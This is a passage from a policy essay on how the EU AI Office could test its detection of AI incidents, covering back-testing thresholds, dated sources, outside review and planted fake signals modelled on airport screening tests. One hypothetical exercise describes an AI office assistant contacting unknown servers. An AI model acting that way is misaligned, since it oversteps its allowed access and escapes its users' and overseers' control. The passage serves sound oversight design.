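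Staff should set the thresholds using events from one year and test them on events from the next, or the rules will mostly describe the events used to set them. They also need dated copies of their sources, because companies edit web pages and database maintainers correct old entries. If the Office uses a language model to sort the old reports, the model's training data may include accounts of the incident it is supposed to predict. Testing on cases that never became public avoids this problem.

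An outsider should also check the method. AISI commissioned a review of its risk assessment methods for about £64,000, according to Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*. That is less than 1% of what the AI Office is spending on its technical contracts.

### Planted signals

Back-testing checks the rules but not the staff, who may be on holiday, misread a report or send it to the wrong unit. Airports test for the same problem. Their X-ray software inserts pictures of fake weapons into images of real bags, and undercover testers try to get past the screeners. In 2015, such testers reportedly got through American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

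Planting signals also keeps people alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures had one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Officials who read hundreds of harmless complaints are also looking for something rare.

The Office could plant 20 signals a year. If 14 reach the right official within five days, the success rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%, so it would take a few years to tell a real improvement from luck. Staff can learn from the failures sooner, by tracing where each signal got stuck.

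The best exercises would divide the evidence of a single danger among several organisations. For example, a Finnish authority receives a complaint that an office assistant has been contacting unknown servers. A business that builds on the same model reports odd traffic to the AI Office in English. A provider that has agreed to take part records a third sign in its log of near misses. None of the three looks alarming alone, so the exercise tests whether anyone connects them.

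Two people outside the unit should know which signals are fake and stop the exercise before anyone calls an uninvolved company or warns the public. The exercise should not include fake reports sent through the whistleblower tool, because an official who has been fooled by an invented engineer might doubt the next real one.
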